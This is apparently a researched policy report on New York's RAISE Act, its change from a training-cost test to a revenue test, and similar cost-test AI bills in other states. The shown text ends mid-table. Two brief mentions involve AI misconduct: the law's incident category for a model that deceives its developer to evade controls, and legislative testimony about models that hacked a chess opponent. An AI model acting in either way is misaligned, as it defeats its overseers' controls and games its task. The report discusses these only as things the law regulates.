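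## Why did New York replace the cost test with a revenue test, and who is covered now?

New York took its revenue test from California. Governor Hochul wanted the RAISE Act to match SB 53, a California law enacted in September 2025 that divides developers by revenue. Her published reasons were uniformity and clearer duties, and she did not publicly argue that revenue was a better test than training cost.

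Under the amended law, developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework, and can be fined by the attorney general, only if their revenue is above a threshold. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would have had to meet every requirement in the text as signed, but it now has only a few duties and faces no fine under the law for ignoring them.

### How a governor changes a bill that has already passed

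A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. To get changes, the governor can negotiate chapter amendments with the sponsors and legislative leaders before signing, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. These amendments are named for the numbered "chapters" in which the state publishes each year's new laws.

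The governor's leverage is the veto. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe Hochul as an active user of the process. The RAISE Act passed in June with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. But the legislature was not due back until January, and members who vote for a bill won't always vote to override a veto of it.

The timing also helped Hochul. The legislature passed the bill in June but did not deliver it to her until December. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act, so the sponsors had less than two weeks to negotiate the whole text.

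### The December rewrite

Hochul sent the legislature a marked-up copy of the bill on a Tuesday in December 2025, apparently December 9. She had crossed out the entire text and substituted California's SB 53 almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this first, citing two unnamed people who had reviewed the document, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported the same from its own unnamed sources. The amended law supports their account of the rewrite, since it repeals the old article completely and uses California's definitions.

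The sources were less reliable on some details. One told Axios that the rewrite no longer required companies to report security incidents, although SB 53 has a reporting rule. Lapowsky wrote that developers would have to report only after harm had occurred. That is true of three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the amended law. The fourth doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

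The anonymous accounts of Hochul's motives are even weaker evidence. One source told Lapowsky that a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums, had "scared" Hochul. The group was Leading the Future, funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That week it had started advertising against Bores, a candidate for Congress. But the source called this a "gut reaction", and Bores had himself raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

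Lapowsky's sources also said the redline went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had wanted. The group reportedly preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If so, Hochul was not simply acting on the local lobby's requests, though Axios reports that other AI companies and startups had urged her to follow SB 53 more closely.

The sponsors won back several provisions in the negotiations that followed. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53 gives developers 15 days for most incidents. The redline capped every fine at $1 million, but the final agreement allowed $3 million for repeat violations. New York also created an oversight office with power to make rules, which has no equivalent in California's law. The sponsors did not win back the cost test or the distillation rule. Perhaps they cared more about reporting and enforcement,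 or perhaps Hochul would not compromise on who was covered.

### The reasons people gave in public

In her approval memo, issued when she signed the act on December 19, Hochul criticized its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo's account of the agreed changes, which includes safety frameworks with standardized criteria, the 72-hour reports and the new office. The quoted passage does not mention training costs or revenue. The definition of compute cost did lack specifics, but Hochul seems to have been objecting to vagueness about what companies had to do, since her remedy was a standard list of topics for their frameworks.

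Her press release was more direct about California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her as welcoming "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Industry lobbyists had similarly argued that companies needed uniform state laws to have certainty. Both arguments support the $500 million test only because California already had it, and they would have supported a cost test equally if California had kept the one in SB 1047.

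The sponsors presented the outcome as a win. Bores said that they had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill" and had raised the floor for AI safety laws. Their joint release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), also calls the act a new floor. It says the act requires the largest developers to create "safety and security protocols", a term used in the signed text that the agreed changes would replace.

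One of Lapowsky's sources criticized the rewrite, saying that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. Lapowsky added that copying SB 53 was largely redundant because the large developers already had the same duties in California, so the main gain would be a second attorney general who could punish violations. That was a fair criticism of the redline, but the final agreement added more than a second enforcer.

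### From the signing to the amended law

Legislators introduced the agreed text on January 6, 2026, as identical bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. Hochul signed S8828 on March 27, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The signed text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. Eight days later, Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. The cost test and the distillation rule may therefore have been in force for about a week. This probably mattered little, because the act would not have affected a company much unless it released a model or had an incident in those eight days.

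Some summaries also attribute changes to the amendment that it didn't make. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, says that the amendment removed a yearly audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, but the sponsors had already deleted both in June 2025, before either house voted. The article's description of the old spending test, with $5 million for a single model, also comes from an earlier version of the bill.

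### What the amended tests measure

California's drafters first considered a revenue test of $100 million, but the figure was $500 million by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53. New York copied the $500 million figure and, almost word for word, California's two-part definition of a frontier model.

The model must be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The signed text had covered any AI model that passed its tests, so a very large model that could only design proteins might have counted before. It would probably not count now, even if it were dangerous.

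The developer must also have trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The signed text had left unclear which stages belonged to the "final training run", and this rule settles the question.

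The law is less clear about whose operations count. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more. The resulting model took more than 10^26 operations in total, but the law defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the firm used only a tiny fraction of that total. The better reading is that the firm is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine says the definition excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models, but it does not mention fine-tuning. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

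Under the words "intends to use", a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations. The signed text covered only companies that had already trained a frontier model. This earlier start restores part of what the sponsors gave up in June 2025, when they deleted the duty to write a safety protocol before training. It would help little if thieves stole a start-up's first model during training, because the start-up would have to report the theft only if it led to death or bodily injury.

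The $500 million test also counts the revenues of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A laboratory with no sales is therefore "large" if its parent company sells $30 billion of advertising. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, whatever its revenue. The law does not define control, which could matter for laboratories whose biggest investors are also their main suppliers of computing.

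### Could a pruned model still count?

The amended law has no distillation rule, but its phrase "other material modifications" may cover some small distilled models, depending on how the developer makes them.

One method is to prune a trained model, which means deleting some of its parameters, and then retrain what is left, often by distillation from the original. Suppose a developer prunes half the parameters from a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, then uses another 10^24 to retrain the rest. The smaller model still contains parameters from the original run, so the developer has modified "a preceding foundation model" and the original run's compute counts. The total is 3.01 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold.

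The law adds the operations used for material changes to the original model's total. A lawyer would gain little by arguing that the changes were not "material", because the product would then still be essentially the old frontier model.

The laboratory could instead train a new small model from scratch on the large model's answers, using 10^25 operations. Because no training run produced parameters for both models, on the natural reading only those operations count toward the small model's total, and it is not a frontier model. Two models of the same size and ability could therefore have different legal status because of how they were trained, which customers can't see.

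The amended law may be broader than the signed text for pruned models, because it lacks the signed text's $5 million floor for distilled models. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's top speed, the 10^24 operations of retraining would cost about $1.4 million, which is below that floor.

Counting the pruned model has a modest effect on the laboratory. The law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large frontier developer partly sets that standard itself, because it explains in its own framework how it decides when a model has changed that much.

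### The same companies under both texts

The hypothetical examples below assume that each company offers its models in New York and that the distiller's teacher models met the main test in the signed text.

| Company | Signed text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Young laboratory with $20 million in revenue and one model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $280 million | Large developer, all duties | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
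| Technology company with $50 billion in revenue and one model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $95 million | No duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |
| Distiller with $2 billion in revenue and ten models that cost $12 million each, all below 10^26 operations | Large developer, all duties | No duties |
| Foreign developer with $1 billion in worldwide revenue and one model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $280 million | Large developer, all duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |
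| Laboratory with no sales, a parent with $30 billion in revenue, and one model that took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost $280 million | Large developer, all duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |

Critics had young laboratories in mind. Lapowsky noted that the RAISE Act's main provisions would have applied to developers with powerful models and little revenue, but would not under Hochul's proposal.

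The change has the opposite effect on the technology company, which trained its model efficiently enough to keep the cost below $100 million. The signed text would not have covered that model at all. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the revenue test as narrowing the set of developers with additional duties. The test does exclude laboratories with few sales, but it also moves a high-revenue company with a cheap frontier model from no duties to all of them. Few companies could train a frontier model for less than $100 million at late-2026 prices.

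The distiller is no longer covered because none of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Deleting the distillation rule therefore excludes companies that distill on a large scale but have no model above that threshold. Neither text covered DeepSeek's V3.

The law does not exempt foreign developers. Its revenue definition is not limited to American sales, and it applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Collecting a fine from a company with no American presence would be as hard as before.

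The subsidiary is covered under both texts. Its own spending was enough under the signed text, while the amended law counts its parent's revenue. Without that rule, the subsidiary would have only the lighter duties, and any conglomerate could reduce its duties by putting its researchers in a separate company.

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a laboratory that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 1, 2028. The law is unclear about a start-up that a high-revenue company buys mid-year, because the two were not affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

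### What smaller frontier developers must still do

| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
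| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register with the state and pay a share of the oversight office's costs | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties that the attorney general can seek | None in the act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

The basic transparency report is a short document that lists the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies already publish nearly all of this when they release a model, and they can meet the requirement with a longer document that includes it.

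The incident reports matter more, because the state would learn of an accident at a small laboratory as quickly as one at Google. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, any frontier developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The penalty clause applies only when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, report an incident, tell the truth about risk or follow its own framework. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but doesn't risk a fine under that clause. Two law firms describe this differently. Davis Polk correctly says enforcement is aimed at large frontier developers, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines among the provisions for all frontier developers, an easy mistake because the duties themselves cover all of them. The act provides no specific remedy against smaller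 developers, though the attorney general may have powers under other laws, which the act leaves in place.

The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large, so publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more to these companies than the fine.

### Is revenue a better test than spending?

Revenue is much easier to measure than compute cost. Companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, and auditors check it every year at listed companies. To calculate compute cost, a developer may have to choose between rental price indexes or decide which experiments belonged to the final training run. A developer that has worked out its status in California can use the same answer in New York, and Cooley thinks companies can run one compliance program for both states if they allow for the differences.

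Revenue is also harder to manipulate than training cost. A developer near the cost limit could have stayed under it by using shorter number formats or choosing a cheaper price index. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework, and the affiliate rule stops them from avoiding the revenue threshold by splitting sales among subsidiaries. The law does not define "gross revenues", so a laboratory that sells through a cloud company might count the customer's whole payment or only its own share. This would matter only to a developer close to $500 million.

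The argument against a revenue test is that revenue has nothing to do with danger, since a model is no safer when its maker has few customers. Compute cost was also a poor measure of danger, but it was at least tied to the model's training.

Defenders of the amended law can reply that the 10^26 threshold already identifies capable models, and that revenue only determines how much paperwork a company can handle. This argument works well for a start-up that trains and sells one frontier model. The company publishes its transparency report, outsiders can test the model, and the company will reach $500 million in revenue fairly soon if the model is good.

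The revenue test works poorly for a laboratory that raises billions of dollars and releases nothing. Such a laboratory would never owe a transparency report, which is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. Only large frontier developers must submit summaries of risk from internal use, and a laboratory with no products and no rich parent company does not count as large. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause would not apply to either duty. Yet unless its models were stolen or escaped, they could cause harm only through internal use.

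Few companies are likely to be in this position at the same time. Most organizations that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations at late-2026 prices have large sales or a large parent. If computing gets much cheaper, many start-ups will be able to afford such a run and will be frontier developers with the lighter duties. That seems sensible for most of them.

New York could have counted a developer as large if it had either $500 million in revenue or a set amount of training spending, such as $500 million. The cost estimate would then have mattered only for companies below the revenue threshold. But the definition would no longer have matched California's, which was the purpose of the rewrite. Extending the penalty clause to all frontier developers would have been a smaller change and would have fixed the most serious part of the problem without a new test.

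### Registration and enforcement

Under the amended law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must identify the developer, its New York offices, its contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. California has no equivalent requirement.

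The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs this system. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks' cybersecurity. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on September 21 that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be DIGIT's deputy director. The office was small for its task, and the law would take effect in a little over three months.

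DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. That deadline weakens the claim that revenue is a known, audited number, because a company's status on January 1 depends on its 2026 revenue, which won't have been audited by then. A company that expects to end the year with revenue near $500 million has to estimate the figure, much as it would have estimated its compute cost, although the final figure will show within months whether it is covered.

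A developer that fails to register, or gives false information and doesn't correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The clause refers to a "large frontier model", which the law never defines but which presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that register, which the signed text did not require. The list will show the public for the first time which companies accept that they have trained, or are training, a model above 10^26 operations, though it will not include the smaller frontier developers.

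On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit will also enforce state laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI.

Neither StateScoop nor EconoTimes mentions any rule or guidance on how to count operations or revenue. DIGIT can make rules to implement the law, which should let it explain what "gross revenues", "control" and "material modifications" mean. The law doesn't give DIGIT express power to change the 10^26 or $500 million figures, but it can recommend changes to the legislature in its yearly reports, the first due in 2028.

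## Which other states wrote training-cost tests into their bills?

Five bills in four other states used training cost to decide which AI developers they covered. Massachusetts, Colorado and Michigan had one each, and Illinois had two. None has become law, and none had a distillation rule like New York's. A Minnesota bill copied the RAISE Act's name and much of its wording but left out every test of size.

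Judging by their wording, three of the five bills seem to draw on California's SB 1047. Legislators filed those three before the New York bill appeared in March 2025, so they did not start as copies of it.

### Three bills from before the RAISE Act

Massachusetts State Senator Barry Finegold filed S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, on January 17, 2025, less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill used SB 1047's term "covered model" and the same test, which covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also kept SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

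S.37 also copied SB 1047's fine-tuning rule, with its limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The dollar limit had no effect at 2025 prices. If 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $42 million, so computing prices would have had to fall by more than three-quarters before the $10 million limit excluded anyone. The rule also didn't cover distillation into a new model, because it defined fine-tuning as adjusting the parameters of the covered model itself.

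S.37 adjusted its dollar figures every year for inflation in the Boston area. A committee replaced the bill with a different one, S.2630, in October 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature.

The next two bills dropped the operation count. Representative Daniel Didech introduced HB 3506 in Illinois on February 7, 2025. Four days later Representatives Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, introduced HB25-1212 in Colorado. Each bill applied to a developer that had trained at least one foundation model with computing worth at least $100 million at cloud prices.

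The two bills imposed very different duties. HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, required a published safety protocol, a risk report every 90 days and a yearly outside audit. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1212* (2025) only protected workers who reported dangers and required companies to set up an anonymous channel for those reports.

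A test in dollars alone is simpler to apply than New York's pair of tests, since nobody has to count operations. But which models it covers depends on the price of computing. On H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% of top speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. On B200 chips at $9.52 an hour, the highest price quoted for late 2026, it buys about 3.4 × 10^25. A law with this test would have covered smaller models during the chip shortage, even though those models were no more dangerous than before.

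### From one model to a year's spending

A company can spend $100 million on training without spending it on any single model. Didech filed an amendment on March 18 that took account of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) applied to a "large developer" that had met two conditions:

- it had developed one foundation model with computing worth at least $5 million
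- in the preceding 12 months, it had developed foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total

The amended bill covered a company that trained four models for $30 million each in one year, which the original bill did not. It also excluded some companies that the original would have covered permanently. A company that had trained a $300 million model stopped being a large developer under the amendment if it then trained nothing for a year, even if millions of people were still using the model.

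A House committee approved the bill on March 20, according to LegiPlex's *Illinois House Bill HB3506* (2025). Didech's second amendment, filed on April 8, left the cost test unchanged but eased the duties. Under this Illinois General Assembly text, developers would report every 180 days instead of every 90, and they could keep the auditor's report on file for the attorney general instead of publishing it. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee on April 11. FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* (2025) lists only one later action, the addition of a co-sponsor in January 2026.

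Colorado's House Judiciary Committee made a similar change on March 4, two weeks before Didech's first amendment, but counted spending from further back. The Colorado General Assembly's amended *House Bill 25-1212* covered companies that had spent at least $20 million on one model in the preceding five years and at least $100 million on all their foundation models in any 12-month period within those five years. Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that the purpose was to keep covering the largest companies if models became cheaper to develop or a company had finished building them.

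Suppose a company spends $150 million on training in 2025, $50 million of it on one model, and then $40 million in each later year. Under the amended Illinois test, it stops being a large developer by the end of 2026. Colorado's test would have covered it until 2030. The longer period makes sense for a whistleblower law, because an employee may discover a danger in a model years after the company trained it.

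Rutinel told the committee that the test left out small businesses, startups and companies such as banks that don't train foundation models. The sponsors expected it to cover about ten companies. Rutinel described the $100 million as spending "in the preceding year", which is narrower than the amended text's five-year reach. TSS Colorado's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado* explained that reach correctly.

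Business groups, including TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Bankers Association, opposed the bill anyway, as did Governor Jared Polis's administration. Michael McReynolds of the state's technology office objected that the definition of a foundation model could include many harmless applications. This objection had some merit because the committee had widened the definition by removing a condition about the training method, but the spending test still excluded any company that made only small applications. His objection about relocation was stronger. The bill protected workers, so a company could probably have reduced its exposure by employing them in another state.

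The committee approved the bill 7–3. The full House then repeatedly postponed debate, the last time on May 5, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the bill as lost.

### Michigan's version

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 in Michigan on June 24, 2025, twelve days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) used almost the same test as the Illinois amendment: spending of at least $5 million on one foundation model and at least $100 million in total over the preceding 12 months. The bill set no threshold for the number of computing operations.

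Michigan did change the date used for prices. New York's signed text used prices on the day training began, while HB 4668 used prices at the time the developer used the computing. (The Illinois amendment used the starting date for its $5 million threshold and the date of use for its $100 million threshold.) The choice of date could decide whether a company was covered. For example, a run of 50 million H100-hours spread evenly from October 2025 to March 2026 would cost $85 million at the starting price but, if the price rose steadily, about $101 million at the prices during the run. Michigan's method tracks the market more closely, but a developer could not have known at the outset whether its run would cross the threshold.

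The bills differed more in what they counted toward the $100 million. New York counted only the final training runs of frontier models. Michigan counted the computing with which a company had "developed" its foundation models and did not mention final runs, so its total arguably included earlier experiments and abandoned attempts.

The meaning of that word could have decided whether Z.ai and MiniMax were large developers under Michigan's bill. Each spent over $100 million on research computing in a year but far less on final runs, so both could have qualified if experiments counted, but neither would have come close if only final runs did.

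Michigan's test also needed no distillation rule to decide who was a large developer, because the cost of every foundation model counted towards the $100 million, however the model was made. The bill would have covered a company that distilled ten models in a year for $12 million each, without anyone having to prove which models it had used as teachers. New York's rule required that proof. Neither bill would have covered a company that distilled one excellent model for $6 million and spent little else.

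### The hearing and the Mackinac Center

Two advocates of regulation spoke for HB 4668 at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, which Nichols covered for the news site Michigan Advance. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment described AI models that, when told to win at chess, hacked their opponent instead. Kroth worried that a system might take the same approach to a hospital or a factory. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said the largest companies already followed safety protocols voluntarily, but wanted the law to stop them from cutting corners as competition increased.

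That argument fits a test based on spending. If the largest companies already do most of what the bill requires, complying adds little work for them, and the companies most likely to skip that work are those spending heavily to catch up.

The bill's definition of "critical risk" included damage of more than $1 billion, but two descriptions of the bill got this figure wrong. Nichols gave it as $100 million, and the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gave it as $1 million. A reader of that analysis could easily have mistaken the bill for one about ordinary business losses.

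The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favors free markets, opposed HB 4668 and a companion bill on crimes committed with AI. It argued that the bills treated new technology as suspect, ignored the value of innovation and would drive AI development out of the state. It also warned that a small business owner could face a mandatory eight-year sentence over customer data in an Excel spreadsheet.

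HB 4668 carried only civil penalties and applied only to developers above the spending test, so the spreadsheet example does not fit it. The prison sentence was in the companion bill, HB 4667, which Nichols reports required intent to use AI to commit a crime. A business owner with untidy records would not meet that condition either.

The claim that the bill would drive companies away is more serious, but it doesn't fit the text well. HB 4668 defined a large developer by how much it had spent, regardless of where it was based or trained its models. A large developer that moved to Ohio would still have been one under the bill, although Michigan might have struggled to enforce the law against a company with no business in the state.

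The Mackinac Center preferred Montana's 2025 "Right to Compute" law, which protects the right to own and use computing technology. By the center's account, that law also requires companies to review their risks every year and to be able to return a system to human control, so the think tank could accept some safety duties. It disliked HB 4668's requirements for published safety protocols, regular risk assessments and outside audits.

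### What "or" did in Illinois

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in Illinois on February 4, 2026. The bill defined a frontier model as one that either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or had a compute cost above $100 million. This definition determined which developers could claim protection from lawsuits.

Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it until the model's release, and had published a transparency report at the release. The bill defined these disasters in almost the same way as New York's signed text had.

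SB 3444 joins its compute and cost tests with "or", so it covers a model that passes either one. If Epoch AI's lower estimate of the operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is right, that model passed only the cost test, so SB 3444 would have covered it and New York's signed text would not have.

A wider definition in SB 3444 gave more companies protection and left more people without a claim for compensation if one of those companies had been careless, whereas in a law that imposes duties, it would make more companies subject to them.

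SB 3444 also gave developers who wanted protection in Illinois a reason to raise their cost estimates, whereas developers near New York's cost limit had a reason to keep theirs low. Raising an estimate was easy because SB 3444 never defined "compute cost". Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $53 million at $2 per H100-hour, but about $160 million at Amazon's price of $5.97. Meta could have argued for the higher price, or added the cost of experiments, and claimed protection for a model well below the compute threshold. A court might have rejected the argument, but it would have had little in the bill's text to base that decision on.

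The $100 million threshold that exempted startups from duties in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also excluded them from the liability protection in SB 3444. If a startup's small model and Google's large one each contributed to the same kind of disaster, and both companies had been careless but not reckless, Google could have escaped liability under SB 3444 and the startup could not.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents.

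Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind doesn't usually matter legally when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

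The Secure AI Project, which had supported Michigan's bill, opposed this one. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes Wisor, the group's policy director, as saying that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. A campaign group's poll with that wording is not strong evidence, since few people would favor exempting any industry without being told what they would get in return.

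The strongest argument for SB 3444 is that rewarding developers for publishing a safety plan may meet less resistance than fining them for failing to. But by February 2026 the reward would have achieved very little, because California's SB 53 already required large frontier developers to publish such plans. SB 3444 accepted compliance with another state's similar law as compliance with its own, so the biggest companies could have gained protection in Illinois for work California already required. The bill also did not require developers to keep following their protocols after releasing a model, which is when most of the harm would happen.

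Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it did not. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline from March 27 to April 24 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026) and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (BillTrack50). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed another bill, SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws.

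### A RAISE Act for everyone in Minnesota

Minnesota's SF 4509 has the same full name as New York's law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act. Its sponsor is State Senator Erin Maye Quade, according to Legilist's *SF 4509* (2026), and it was introduced in the Senate on March 17, 2026. By then, both New York's original text and its agreed replacement were available to copy, because legislators there had published the replacement in January.

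Minnesota's *SF 4509* (2026) follows the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, before the text was replaced. It has the "safety and security protocol", the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, all of which the replacement dropped or changed. Like the passed version and unlike the earlier drafts, SF 4509 has no outside audits or whistleblower section, and it defines critical harm by a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, without the word "creation", which New York's sponsors deleted three days before the final votes.

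SF 4509 contains no compute threshold, cost test or revenue test. A "developer" is anyone who has trained at least one artificial intelligence model, and the definition of a model includes any information system that implements AI and uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs. A student who trains a spam filter is a developer, and so is a hospital that trains a program to predict how many beds it will need. Before using the program, the hospital would have to write a safety protocol for preventing disasters, publish it and send it to the attorney general.

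The bill also lowers New York's threshold for a disaster from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 25, counts mental injuries, and cuts the minimum damage from $1 billion to $1 million. It lets injured people sue, which New York's text ruled out. These changes broaden the New York text in several places, which suggests that the drafters left out the test deliberately. Still, the sponsors probably didn't want to require disaster plans for systems as simple as spam filters.

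Minnesota's sponsors could not have given the reassurance about Excel that Bores gave in New York. Boldon joined SF 4509 as a co-author on April 7, the last action the Minnesota Legislature lists for the bill. The House version, Katie Jones's HF 4532, went to a committee on March 23, according to Legilist's *HF 4532* (2026).

### Who copied whom

None of these bills names the text its drafter worked from. What they do contain is shared wording, and in one case a leftover.

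As introduced, Illinois's HB 3506 regulated "foundation models" and "critical risk", but its definition of an employee included advisers who worked on "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives". The bill didn't define those terms or use them anywhere else. They come from SB 1047 and were reused in S.37. Whoever drafted the Illinois bill almost certainly started from SB 1047 or something based on it and missed a sentence when changing the terms. Didech's first amendment removed the phrase.

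The three-part definitions of a foundation model in HB 3506 and Colorado's HB25-1212 also differ by only a few words. Both bills required companies to send monthly updates to anyone who reported a danger anonymously, to keep the records for seven years, and to show them every quarter to directors without a conflict of interest. Two drafters would not have arrived at all of that separately. Because the bills were only four days apart, it seems more likely that both offices received the same template than that one state copied the other, though no document confirms this.

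Michigan's link to Illinois is closer, and HB 4668 resembles Didech's March amendment more than the April one. Like the March amendment, it requires reports every 90 days and a published audit, while the April amendment required reports every 180 days and an unpublished audit. HB 4668 also counts corporate officers as employees, which the April text did not. Lightner's drafter therefore worked from the March amendment or from a template on which that amendment was based.

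The connection between Illinois and New York is harder to trace. New York's original bill also combined $5 million for one model with $100 million in total, and it dates from the same month as Didech's first amendment. The two states probably didn't choose the same pair of numbers independently within a few weeks. One could have borrowed them from the other, or both from a third party. New York applied the numbers differently, counting only frontier models and setting no 12-month limit.

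The dates make it clear that the two 2026 bills borrowed from New York's, rather than the reverse. SF 4509 took New York's title and text. SB 3444 used New York's figures for critical harm, its phrase "safety and security protocol" and its term "compute cost", but left out the definition of that term. The omission suggests that the drafter copied New York's definition of a frontier model, changed "and" to "or", and did not copy the rest.

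Advocacy groups would be an obvious route for sharing drafts. The Secure AI Project spoke for Michigan's bill and against SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, but a group can publicly support a bill it had no part in writing. The bill-tracking site LegiPlex lists several of these bills as earlier filings of HB 3506. That list isn't evidence of copying, because it includes SF 4509, which was introduced in Minnesota's Senate thirteen months after HB 3506.

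| Bill | Sponsor and date | Test | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts S.37 | Finegold, January 17, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million on one model; for fine-tuning a covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Committee replaced it with S.2630 in October 2025 |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Didech, February 7, 2025 | As introduced, at least $100 million on one model; in both amendments, at least $5 million on one model and $100 million in total over 12 months | Back in the House Rules Committee since April 2025 |
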